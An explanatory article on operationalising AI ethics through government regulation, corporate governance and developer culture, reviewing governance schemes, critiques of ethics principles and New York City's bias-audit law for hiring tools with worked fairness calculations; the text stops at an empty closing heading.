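# Putting AI ethics into practice through government regulation, corporate governance and developer culture

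## What are the three levels, and where does the idea come from?

AI ethics is the branch of applied ethics concerned with how people should build and use artificial intelligence. It is best known for principles such as fairness, safety and transparency, which are general aims that do not specify who must do what. Putting AI ethics into practice means specifying this, and accounts of how to do so commonly divide the work among three levels. The first is government regulation, in which states and the European Union make and enforce binding rules. The second is corporate governance, in which companies decide who in the firm has authority over its AI. The third is developer culture, the habits and incentives that engineering teams follow when building the systems, some of which may be unwritten.

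No single author invented this division. Versions of it have appeared since 2017, and they draw the lines in different places.

### The wave of guidelines

In the late 2010s, companies, ministries, professional societies and campaign groups began publishing ethical principles for AI in large numbers. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 84 such documents, 88% of them from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. More than a third of the documents came from the United States and the United Kingdom combined, and none came from an African or South American country acting on its own.

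The texts contained eleven principles, none of which appeared in all 84 documents. Five appeared in more than half: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or the duty to avoid harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). The rest were less common, with sustainability in 14 documents and solidarity in 6.

These counts make the agreement look stronger than it was. A document counted as supporting transparency whether it called for open source code, explanations in plain language or better communication. Data protection offices and non-profits mainly wanted audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Some texts assigned responsibility to developers, others to designers, "institutions" or "industry". Some recommendations also conflicted. For example, larger and more varied datasets might reduce bias, but people who control their own data may decline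 to contribute to them. Jobin and colleagues found the documents unclear about who should enforce the principles and how an organisation could comply with them. Thirteen documents named no audience, and only three singled out developers or designers beyond the issuer's own staff.

Reviews of larger collections of guidelines have reached similar conclusions. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) lists several, including a 2023 review that found 17 recurring principles in 200 guidelines. Another, by Franzke in 2022, covered 70 guidelines and concluded that they largely ignored how to apply the principles to actual technology. Governments also adopted the vocabulary. "Ethical AI use" is a principle in 68 of the 74 national AI strategies that *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) compares.

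Most of this material was not legally binding. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics has the support of 193 countries, but it creates no legal duty for them and offers companies only guidance. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, analysed 13 documents that supranational bodies issued between 2018 and 2025, and found that the EU's texts had moved from ethical principles towards enforcement, risk classes and technical compliance. The main instrument of that change is the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024. Accountability, a core principle for the EU's expert group in 2018, is less prominent in the later texts, which focus on compliance and value chains.

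### What it means to operationalise a principle

Operationalising a principle means turning it into duties, decisions, tests and habits that someone carries out. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) collects reusable practices for companies and engineers. It starts from the complaint that practitioners with only the principles have little beyond "truisms".

To make AI more transparent, a legislature can require companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine. Someone in the company then has to decide which products the duty covers and who signs them off. A designer has to write the notice, and a tester has to check that users see it. If the designer hides the notice in a settings menu, users won't see it, even if the legislature and the company did their part well.

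The three levels differ in who acts, on what authority, and over how much.

Government regulation is the work of legislators, ministries and the agencies that enforce their rules. Public law gives them the authority to demand documents, impose fines or ban a product. They can do this to every company in a market at once, so a careful firm does not lose out to a careless competitor. Golpayegani and colleagues explain that an EU regulation binds private companies without any further national law, and that individuals can rely on it in ordinary courts. The AI Act, which is an EU regulation, also covers companies outside the Union when their systems affect people inside it.

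Corporate governance is the work of boards, executives, committees and the managers responsible for legal matters, privacy, security and risk. Their authority comes from ownership and employment. They can set policy, grant or withhold funding, order a review and stop a release. This authority applies only within the company, except for what the company can require of suppliers and customers by contract.

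Developer culture is harder to define, because much of it consists of what a team takes for granted. Lu and colleagues count product managers, designers, data scientists, developers, testers and operators among the people at this level. They have little formal authority, since a manager can overrule them, but they choose the data, write the tests, and notice or miss faults. They usually influence one product at a time, but more directly than people at the other levels do.

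### How the scheme took shape

Gasser and Almeida (2017), in *A Layered Model for AI Governance*, proposed an early scheme with three layers, none of them specific to companies. They borrowed the idea of layers from computer networking, where engineers manage a complex system by splitting it into parts that depend on one another as little as possible. The technical layer, at the bottom, holds the data and algorithms, with standards for matters such as accuracy and auditability. Above it, the ethical layer holds principles that apply to every kind of AI. In their example, an insurer's software violates the principle of equal treatment by charging one group higher premiums because of gender or age. In the social and legal layer, at the top, societies create institutions and allocate responsibility, for instance by setting up an agency that certifies AI systems.

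These are kinds of norm. A single company could be working on all of them at once, and the model would not show who in the company had to act. Gasser and Almeida also argued against leaving everything to the state, because few people outside the laboratories understood the technology, societies disagreed about what they wanted from it, and lawmakers had to act under great uncertainty. They therefore looked beyond "simple state-centric, command-and-control regulatory schemes". They suggested developing standards and principles in the near term and legislation for mature applications later. Europe roughly followed that order, with ethics guidelines in 2019 and a statute in 2024.

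The version whose levels are groups of people comes from Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. His *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (2020) makes 15 recommendations, five each for the team, the organisation and the industry.

The recommendations for teams include audit trails, testing for bias and user interfaces that explain what the system is doing. An audit trail is a log that lets engineers reconstruct a failure, much as investigators use an aircraft's flight recorder. The recommendations for organisations include leaders visibly committing to safety, staff reporting failures and near misses, and internal review boards like those hospitals use to discuss what went wrong. At the industry level, accounting firms would audit AI systems from outside and insurance companies would compensate people for failures.

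Shneiderman places government regulation and culture differently from how people usually divide the three levels now. Regulation is one of the five industry recommendations, listed under independent oversight, which puts laws with penalties at the same level as advice from professional societies. Culture belongs to the organisation, where managers create a "safety culture" through hiring, training and reporting, while the team's list consists of engineering practices and tools. The phrase "developer culture" therefore combines things that Shneiderman kept separate, and this affects who is to blame when a team skips its bias tests. The lapse is evidence of bad management if managers create the culture, but it looks like a failure of professional standards if the culture is the team's own.

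Shneiderman soon changed the first of these placements. Shneiderman's book *Human-Centered AI*, published in January 2022, has separate chapters on independent oversight and on government intervention and regulation. In a keynote that June, also titled *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2022) showed the same 15 recommendations on four levels: five for the team, five for the organisation, four for the industry and one for government.

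Lu and colleagues kept the 2020 version, using it to sort practices from 205 academic items and 69 items from industry and government, and left regulation at the industry level. *Responsible AI Governance* (Batool, Zowghi and Bano, 2024) then added a national and an international level, making five. Across the 61 studies it reviewed, the organisation level had the most proposed solutions, with 19. Only five studies specified who should govern, what, when and how. None treated the people who build AI as something to govern, although the review had a category for this. Because 42 of the studies discussed earlier literature and included no fieldwork, the gap at the developer level is better evidence of what scholars had written than of what teams were doing.

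*A Multilevel Framework for AI Governance* (Choung, David and Seberger, 2023) instead uses governments, corporations and citizens as its levels. They are connected by trust, which the framework divides into competence, integrity and benevolence. Corporations bear most of the burden, under pressure from government policy and public demand. Citizens need some understanding of AI before they can exert that pressure, and Choung and colleagues call it unrealistic and even unfair to rely on them alone, because most people know little about the risks of such a new technology. The framework includes engineers only as individuals within corporations, whose judgement might improve with training in virtue ethics, the ethics of good character.

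The closest recent scheme to this one comes from *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026), a study of how a startup puts company policy into daily practice. The scheme places regulation and technical standards at the industry level, policies and management systems at the organisation level, and development work at the team level.

| Scheme | Levels | Where government regulation sits | Where engineers sit |
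|---|---|---|---|
| Gasser and Almeida, 2017 | Social and legal; ethical; technical | Social and legal layer | No place of their own |
| Shneiderman, 2020 | Team; organisation; industry | Inside industry | Team |
| Shneiderman, 2022 | Team; organisation; industry; government | A level of its own | Team |
| Choung and colleagues, 2023 | Governments; corporations; citizens | Governments | Inside corporations |
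| Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026 | Industry; organisation; team | Inside industry, with standards | Team |

### Where the lines fall, and who is missing

These authors all hold that principles need mechanisms to put them into practice, and that no single level can provide all of them. They also agree that the upper levels cover many systems in general terms, while the lower levels cover few systems in detail.

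The word "level" is less stable, so two texts can both recommend action "at three levels" and have almost nothing in common. A level can be a kind of norm, as in Gasser and Almeida, a group of actors, as in Shneiderman, or a rank inside one firm. *Approaches to Responsible Governance of GenAI in Organizations* (2025) has a strategic level for the board, a tactical one for heads of business units and an operational one for developers, and it leaves the state out of the scheme. In the hourglass model that Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues present in *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2022), the bottom layer is the AI system itself. Golpayegani and colleagues sort by scale instead. Their macro level is supranational policy, their meso level is national and sectoral policy, and their micro level covers organisations and individuals, including both a company's board and its programmers.

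Shneiderman eventually separated government from industry, with good reason. A standards committee or an industry association can recommend a standard, and a customer may insist on it, but only the state can compel an unwilling company to comply. Combining government and industry in one level hides the difference between a rule and a suggestion, which the early guidelines also blurred.

The version with governments, companies and developers also has a gap, because it has no level for the people who use AI systems or live with the results. Lu and colleagues distinguish the user, such as a loan officer who works with a system's recommendation, from the person it affects, such as the loan applicant. The officer can exercise oversight and the applicant can contest the decision. But in the catalogue's practices for organisations and teams, managers and developers carry out governance, while users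 and applicants appear as people affected by it. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, whose method relies on a company's employees, say that outside participation is still necessary because affected communities can identify harms that developers do not see.

Courts are part of the state, but they fit poorly under regulation because they act when someone brings a case and often apply discrimination or liability laws that are older than the technology. Shneiderman's scheme included one recommendation for auditors and one for insurers, but replacing "industry" with "government" drops both groups. This is a real loss. The EU's assessment list for trustworthy AI, which its expert group wrote to put the 2019 guidelines into practice, ties accountability to third-party audits and to redress for people harmed by a system, and a company cannot fully provide either on its own.

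The practical argument for keeping only three levels is that governments, companies and engineering teams can all change a system before it reaches anyone, whereas a rejected applicant or a judge usually gets involved afterwards. Auditors and insurers complicate this argument, since an auditor can inspect a system before its release and an insurer can refuse to cover it.

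## Why do written principles change so little by themselves?

The AI guidelines of the late 2010s took much of their content and some of their credibility from medical ethics. Doctors, hospitals and research ethics committees have long worked with the principles of respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group chose four similar principles for AI, with "explicability" in place of doing good. Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that the resemblance is misleading, because principles in medicine rely on four conditions that AI development does not meet.

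### What medicine has and AI development lacks

The first is a common aim. Doctors and patients both want the patient to be well, and law and professional codes give doctors a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. In AI development, the company that builds a system, the client that buys it and the people it assesses may all want different things, and the company's main fiduciary duty is to its shareholders. Only government regulation could change this for a whole market, by making companies legally answerable to the people their systems affect. Engineers can act on conscience, as Google staff did when they protested against a Pentagon contract and a censored search engine for China. But *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found that people who raise ethical issues in technology companies take on great personal risk, and Mittelstadt considers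 it unacceptable for the public to depend on them.

Medicine has also developed a detailed account of what a good doctor does over its long professional history. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt only with professional conduct, and later versions gave more weight to the patient's own wishes. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 responded to Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American research rules of the 1970s responded to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines, work in large international teams and may never learn what happened to the people their systems affected. Such shared norms would have to grow within developer culture, which takes time. Legislators could help by licensing developers, and Mittelstadt suggests starting with those who build riskier systems, such as facial recognition for the police.

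The third condition is a set of proven methods. Doctors seldom reason directly from "justice" or "autonomy", because ethics committees, professional boards and past cases have already turned these words into hospital policy. An AI team has to decide what "fair" means for its own product, and people reasonably disagree about that. Mittelstadt argues that wide agreement on a principle does not justify any particular reading of it, so each step from principle to requirement needs its own defence. Methods for building values into design exist, but researchers had tried them mostly in universities, away from commercial deadlines. Companies and their engineering teams are best placed to develop better ones, since they have the real cases. Mittelstadt wants them to give outside researchers access so that precedents can accumulate.

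Finally, medicine holds doctors accountable for negligence. They face malpractice suits and can lose their licences. The two large professional bodies in computing, the ACM and the IEEE, can expel members, but in most countries expelled members can keep working as before. A company can discipline its staff, but courts, regulators and licensing bodies have to hold the company itself accountable.

### How well the comparison holds

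Medicine has commercial pressures too, from private hospitals to drug companies, but Mittelstadt replies that strict regulation stops these organisations from sacrificing patients to profit. The reply is reasonable, but it gives law a larger role than a list of four conditions suggests, because if regulation keeps commercial hospitals working for patients, the common aim depends partly on legal accountability. Mittelstadt accepts that AI principles could count as a success if they led to a unified legal framework with clear duties to users and to the people whose data companies process. The EU AI Act supplies part of this by putting duties on those who sell and use certain systems, but it does not make a developer owe a job applicant the loyalty that a doctor owes a patient.

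Medicine's own record also weakens the comparison. Many of the profession's rules came after the abuses they now forbid, and Mittelstadt concedes that principles have not been "an unqualified success" there. The paper does not measure how much the principles changed doctors' conduct, separately from the effect of licensing and malpractice law.

Better evidence comes from research on codes of ethics in general. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) which found that merely having a code made no detectable difference to unethical behaviour at work. Codes had an effect only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. This suggests that the problem is not unique to AI.

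### A code of ethics put to the test

The ACM says that its code of ethics should serve as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether it does. The researchers asked 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience to imagine starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. They told 29 of the students and 49 of the professionals that the company's culture was built on the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. They told the others only that the culture was built on strong ethical standards.

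Everyone then read 11 scenarios, most of them adapted from questions programmers had posted online, about topics such as collecting user data or being honest with a customer. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers in any scenario. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran software that detected official tests and cut pollution only during them. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code chose to write the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

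The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general assurance. No group heard nothing about ethics, so the experiment cannot show whether either one has an effect on its own. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could also have missed a modest effect. Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues list six that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code and two that found no effect.

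Hypothetical scenarios measure what people say they would do, without pressure from a manager, and real decisions seldom have only two options. In one way this strengthens the null result, because the ethical answer is easy to give on a questionnaire. If reading a code does not change even that answer, it is unlikely to change what people do under pressure. But a code can also work in ways the experiment did not test, such as when an employee cites it as a reason to refuse an instruction or an employer enforces it for years.

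In a follow-up comparison, none of the nineteen students who recognised the Volkswagen story would write the software, while students who did not mention it were more willing to. Knowing how a real case ended may therefore influence developers more than a list of duties does, although the numbers are small and students who follow such news may differ in other ways.

### Tools for getting from "what" to "how"

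Another response to vague principles is to give developers tools, such as checklists, sets of questions and software that measures bias. In *Ethics as a Service*, Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021) look back on their earlier review, which matched such tools to five principles and to the stages of building an algorithm. They had found many tools, but most were very hard to use, and there was little evidence that any made AI systems easier to govern.

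Morley and colleagues found that almost all the tools for putting AI ethics principles into practice were either too flexible or too strict. A flexible tool lets a team choose whichever definition of fairness suits it. A strict one imposes a single answer where society has not agreed on one, and ignores the differences between, say, a hospital and a school. Many tools also diagnose a problem without helping to fix it, for instance by showing that a dataset is biased but not what to do next. Developers often treat the tools as a one-off test, even though a system's effects can change once people start using it. Morley and colleagues do not blame the principles for these problems, because they see principles as similar to a constitution, which no one expects to regulate medical appliances directly.

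*Operationalising AI ethics* (Morley, Kinsey and colleagues, 2021) reports developers' views from a survey of 54 practitioners and six further interviews. The largest shortages were in practical material. Ethical design specifications would have been useful to 28% of respondents, but only 13% had used any. The gap was much smaller for codes of conduct, which 24% wanted and about 20% had access to. Fewer than two-thirds felt confident that they knew whom to approach with a concern, that anyone would listen, or that they had time to think about ethical implications. Only 13% thought that the executive team should bear some of the responsibility.

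These percentages are rough, since 13% of 54 is seven people. The researchers also recruited through social media and mailing lists, which probably attracted people already interested in ethics, so the situation elsewhere may be worse. A better checklist would not give anyone more time or a manager who listens, which are matters for corporate governance. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) even lists having too many tools among five explanations for the gap between principles and practice. *Challenges of responsible AI in practice*, a 2025 review, also gives five reasons why guidelines have so little effect. Clearer wording would help with the first, that guidelines are abstract, but it would do little where AI development is split among many parties or where nobody inside the company argues for the guidelines and answers for them.

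### Ethics washing

The explanations so far assume that companies want their principles to work. Critics who speak of ethics washing doubt this, and suspect companies of publishing principles to look responsible and to persuade lawmakers that legislation is unnecessary. Companies do have an incentive to do so. As Mittelstadt points out, a developer gives up nothing by signing a code without enforceable obligations, and signing can improve its reputation at once while giving policymakers a reason not to regulate.

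Companies' motives for writing ethics codes are harder to establish than their incentives. *Responsible AI Practices* (Ruster, 2025) cites a 1999 study of ethics programmes in America's largest companies. Most had adopted policies and codes, but some put them into practice far more than others. These companies were not facing an AI law. Empty codes can spread simply because writing one is the easiest part of an ethics programme, so an empty code is weak evidence of a plan to avoid regulation. Binding law does not rule out the problem, since a company can take the formal steps a rule requires without changing its product, which is known as symbolic compliance.

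In *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022), Luke Munn calls the principles meaningless, because people dispute what they require; isolated, because ethics has little place in the industry or in its engineers' education; and toothless, because breaking them has no consequences. He also argues that they do harm by absorbing money and effort that could go into work such as auditing.

Elettra Bietti answered this kind of criticism two years earlier, in *From ethics washing to ethics bashing*. Bietti agrees that companies misuse the language of ethics, but objects when critics conclude that ethics itself is only public relations. Moral philosophy is a way of examining choices, including the choice between self-regulation and law, and without such reasoning it is hard to say what is wrong with ethics washing. The two positions are largely compatible, because Munn criticizes published lists of principles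 and Bietti defends a form of inquiry.

Munn's charge that principles are toothless has at least one important exception. The EU expert group's 2019 guidelines set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Stix (2021), in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, reports that the European Commission then used them as the basis for the legal obligations on high-risk systems in its initial proposal for an AI law. Stix admits such clear cases are rare, and notes that critics accused the expert group of giving industry too much influence and of blurring the "red lines" that AI should not cross. The requirements gained legal force only because a public authority took them up.

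### Whether there is a gap at all

Writers on this subject usually describe a gap between principles and practice, which toolkits and frameworks are supposed to bridge. Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, reject this image because it implies that principles and practice are separate, that work proceeds from one to the other, and that neither changes. In their fieldwork, they found three startups revising their principles and practices together, with values that shifted with time and circumstances. Ruster elsewhere borrows a comparison with steering a ship, in which the helmsman keeps adjusting course after seeing the effect of the last adjustment.

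*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) reaches a similar view from 14 interviews with people who build, study or govern AI systems against human trafficking. Commercial motives explain less in this field, because nearly everyone wants to reduce exploitation. The interviewees still disagreed about what that required. One organisation assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so it built a support chatbot with no accounts, no stored internet addresses and a button for leaving quickly. An investigator who worked with intelligence data also accepted privacy as a principle, but took it to mean keeping the collected data secure, and held that people who exploit others have no right to privacy.

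Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify four points at which an ethical concern can get lost. People may not notice it, as with one investigator who had little to say when asked about racial profiling. They may notice it but give something else priority, as when a supplier of business software said that revenue had to come first. They may judge it important but lack the time, money or authority to act, or pass the responsibility to whoever uses the system. Or they may build in only a narrow version of it, such as checking data for bias without asking whether anyone should collect it.

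If this is right, ethics training and clearer principles mostly address the first point. The others call for a record of who made each trade-off and why, budgets and authority, and someone to maintain the system after the project ends. The study also suggests that some choices that look technical are ethical decisions. Some features of escort advertisements that developers use as signs of trafficking also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work, so the choice of features determines whom the police will investigate. An ethics review of the finished system may come too late to question that choice.

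The evidence for this view is limited. Three startups that were already working on their principles are unlikely to be typical, and Do-Ngoc and Carmel relied on what people told them, without watching them work or interviewing survivors. *Navigating the responsible AI landscape* (Cools, 2025), a study based on 22 interviews at the BBC, found a discernible gap between principles and practice on transparency and explainability. Do-Ngoc and Carmel's four points also describe losses between what people value and what they build, so their account divides the gap into parts more than it shows that no gap exists.

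If a company's principles keep changing along with its practice, outsiders also cannot easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards. A fixed text at least gives them something to compare its conduct with. Do-Ngoc and Carmel's proposal to document the reasoning behind design decisions would help, especially if the record includes rejected options. One team in their study considered photographing workers to tell apart those with similar names, but decided the risk of harm was too great. Someone inspecting the finished tool would see that it held no photographs, but not that the team had considered them or why it rejected them.

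## What does each level decide when a hiring tool has to be fair?

Fairness is one of the most common principles in AI ethics. Suppose an employer uses software to score job applications, and recruiters interview the applicants with the highest scores. Lawmakers can require the employer to measure whether the tool favours some groups over others. The employer then has to decide how large a difference between groups it will accept. The engineers' choices about data and scoring affect how large that difference is.

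### What New York City's law requires

Hiring is a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, but New York City regulated it first. The city passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), it was the world's first law to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer may use an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool beforehand. These duties apply even if the tool only sorts applications at an early stage. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, according to a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

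The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who move forward in the hiring process. The auditor then compares each rate with the highest one:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

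A ratio of 1 means the group did as well as the most successful group. The auditor calculates ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants.

The published summary must include the ratios, the number of applicants in each group and the source of the data. Auditors cannot work for, or have a financial interest in, the employer or the tool's vendor, but the city does not approve them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on AI auditing, notes that the rules leave many decisions to the auditor, including how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

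New York City's Local Law 144 does not require employers to take any particular action in response to an audit, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it might still break federal, state or city discrimination law. The department refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. Illinois has gone further. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), amendments to the state's Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026 require notice and also prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions.

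Employers must notify candidates who live in New York City at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must include the qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess and instructions for requesting an alternative selection process. DLA Piper describes this as a right to opt out, but the city's rule does not require employers to provide an alternative.

### Two ways to test the same result

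Employers looking for a pass mark often use the four-fifths rule from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. Under this rule, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, which means a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The city's department says its calculations are consistent with the guidelines, but it left the 80% threshold out of its own rule. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) cites both the federal rule and the city's ratios as examples of how established audits use numerical disparities.

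Suppose a company receives applications from 400 men and 300 women, and its tool selects 120 of the men and 66 of the women for interview. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.22, so the impact ratio for women is 0.22 ÷ 0.30, or 0.73, which is below the 0.8 threshold. If the tool had selected six more women and the same number of men, the women's rate would have been 0.24 and the ratio exactly 0.8.

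A statistician would also ask whether chance could explain the difference. The usual test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance:

z = (0.30 − 0.22) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/400 + 1/300)]

Here p is the overall selection rate, 186 out of 700, or about 0.27. The standard error is about 0.034 and z is about 2.4. If the tool tended to select men and women at the same rate, a z beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur about one time in 20, so by this test chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference in selection rates.

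With half as many applicants and the same selection rates, the ratio is still 0.73, but z falls to about 1.7. The tool still fails the four-fifths rule, but the difference is no longer statistically significant. With a large pool, a tool can pass the four-fifths rule even though the difference is significant, as in the last row of this table, which is also invented.

| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Below 0.8? | z | Beyond 1.96? |
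|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 of 400 | 66 of 300 | 0.73 | Yes | 2.4 | Yes |
| 60 of 200 | 33 of 150 | 0.73 | Yes | 1.7 | No |
| 1,200 of 4,000 | 780 of 3,000 | 0.87 | No | 3.7 | Yes |

The two tests disagree because the ratio measures the size of the gap, while z measures how hard the gap is to explain by chance. A large employer can pass the four-fifths rule even when its gap is almost certainly not due to chance, and a small employer can fail it because of a few decisions. The federal guidelines allow for both cases, but Local Law 144 requires only the ratio, and the city has set no standard for statistical significance.

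Small groups are the hardest to assess because one selection can change their ratio substantially. In one of the city's illustrations, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. If a group makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, the auditor may leave it out of the ratio calculations but must justify the exclusion and still report the group's size and selection rate.

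### Whether the four-fifths rule still applies

On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on law, called the federal guidelines unconstitutional, while acknowledging that they were "still in effect today". Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that holding employers liable for unequal results pushes them to make decisions by race. Its main example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which had to either keep the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better or discard them because of the disparity.

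The case against this view begins with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court held that Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, also covers practices that are fair in form but discriminatory in operation. Congress wrote this liability into the statute in 1991. An employer whose practice has a disparate impact must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and can still lose if it refuses an equally effective alternative that would reduce the disparity. The Office of Legal Counsel would make the employer's defense much easier by presuming that practices such as aptitude tests are job-related.

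The opinion cannot repeal a statute. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that it does not end private lawsuits or state-law claims, so a rejected applicant could still use a low ratio as evidence. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, also plans to rescind its part of the guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. When National Law Review described this plan, the agency had not yet issued the rule, and it said other agencies' use of the guidelines would not change. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

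A separate EEOC proposal could affect New York more directly. The city takes its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a workforce report that employers file with the federal government. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing that report, which would leave the city's rule referring to a form that employers no longer file.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). An employer covered by Local Law 144 still has to calculate its ratios. But if it then changes the tool to select more people from one group, even a neutral-looking change would count as intentional discrimination under the opinion's reasoning. The employer's legal risk is probably lower if it can show that the new version is also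 better at identifying people who can do the job.

### What the company has to settle

Since the city sets no pass mark, the company has to choose one. In the invented example, a company that uses only the four-fifths rule would act on a ratio of 0.73 whatever the number of applicants. One that also requires statistical significance would act if there were 700 applicants but not if there were 350. The company also has to decide whether to apply the pass mark only to men and women or to every combination of sex and race. With more groups, at least one low ratio becomes more likely, even by chance.

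Whoever signs off on the tool may have a stake in whether it is judged fair. A head of recruitment wants to fill vacancies quickly, and a legal department may worry more about lawsuits than about applicants. The company could give the decision to someone who does not depend on the tool, but that person needs the authority to stop its use. The company can also decide in advance what to do after a bad result, such as suspending the tool, having recruiters read the affected applications themselves, or keeping the tool in use for a fixed period while engineers look for the cause. If nobody has decided this, the easiest course is to publish the ratio and keep using the tool, which Local Law 144 allows.

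Many employers buy their tools from vendors, but the city holds the employer, not the vendor, responsible for making sure an audit has taken place. The employer therefore needs a contract that gives it the necessary data. Several employers can share one audit, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs, provided that each has contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Sharing makes audits cheaper, but it can hide a problem at one company. If the invented company's 700 applicants were part of a pool of 20,000, its ratio of 0.73 would barely affect the published figure.

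DLA Piper advises employers to list all the software they use in hiring, to examine with lawyers how much each tool's output affects decisions, and not to assume that a vendor's audit complies with the law. It also suggests that outside lawyers review existing audits under legal privilege, which generally lets a company keep the findings confidential. Such a review can uncover faults that do not appear in the public summary, but applicants may never learn about them.

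### What the engineering team decides

The company's threshold applies to a number that depends heavily on engineering choices, starting with the training data. If a team trains the tool on past hiring decisions, the tool may learn the preferences of the managers who made them. For example, if those managers tended to reject people with career gaps, the tool may give such people low scores, which would disadvantage women if they have more gaps. Removing applicants' sex from the data would not solve this, because the data would still include the gaps.

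The choice of cut-off score matters too. Suppose the invented company's tool only produces scores, and the 186 people selected are those with the highest. Suppose also that 204 of the men and 146 of the women scored above the median. An audit of a scoring tool compares these shares, 0.51 and 0.49, and gets a ratio of 0.95. But the ratio for interviews is 0.73, because the gap between men and women is concentrated among the highest scores. An audit that meets the city's minimum could therefore miss the difference that matters most to applicants.

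Lowering the cut-off might not fix the problem. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids separate cut-offs for men and women, so a lower one would let more of both through. If ten more men and ten more women passed, the ratio would rise only to 0.78.

Missing information can change the result even more. Suppose that 60 of the women whom the tool rejected had left the question about sex blank. The auditor would count 66 selections among 240 women, a rate of 0.275, and the ratio would rise from 0.73 to 0.92 although the tool's decisions had not changed. The city does not let auditors infer missing sex or race from other information. Auditors must report how many people are in the unknown category, but that number does not show whether the missing answers made the tool look better or worse. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring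 systems*, also identify data requirements, data reliability and demographic coverage as problems with audits under the law. They work for a company that makes software for such audits, so they know the difficulties well but also have a product to promote.

Combining groups can hide differences. In another of the city's illustrations, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". The ratio for women as a whole is 0.82, just above four-fifths, but for Asian women it is 0.33. The sample included only 12 Asian women, so the low ratio might be due to chance, but a team that compared only men with women would not see it. The law requires ratios for combinations of sex and race but not for age or disability, so the company and its engineers decide whether to test for those. A team can also misuse a fairness metric by treating a good ratio as proof that the tool is fair in every respect.

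The team also chooses when to test. The city's deadline depends on the date of the last audit, not on when engineers last changed the model, so a careful team would repeat the test after each significant change. Before a tool's first use, the employer has no results of its own, but it can rely on an audit of other employers' data or on test data. If it uses test data, the team may have to invent or collect a set of applications. The city has set no requirements for this data, and the team's choices will affect the ratio that the employer publishes.

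### How the law has worked in practice

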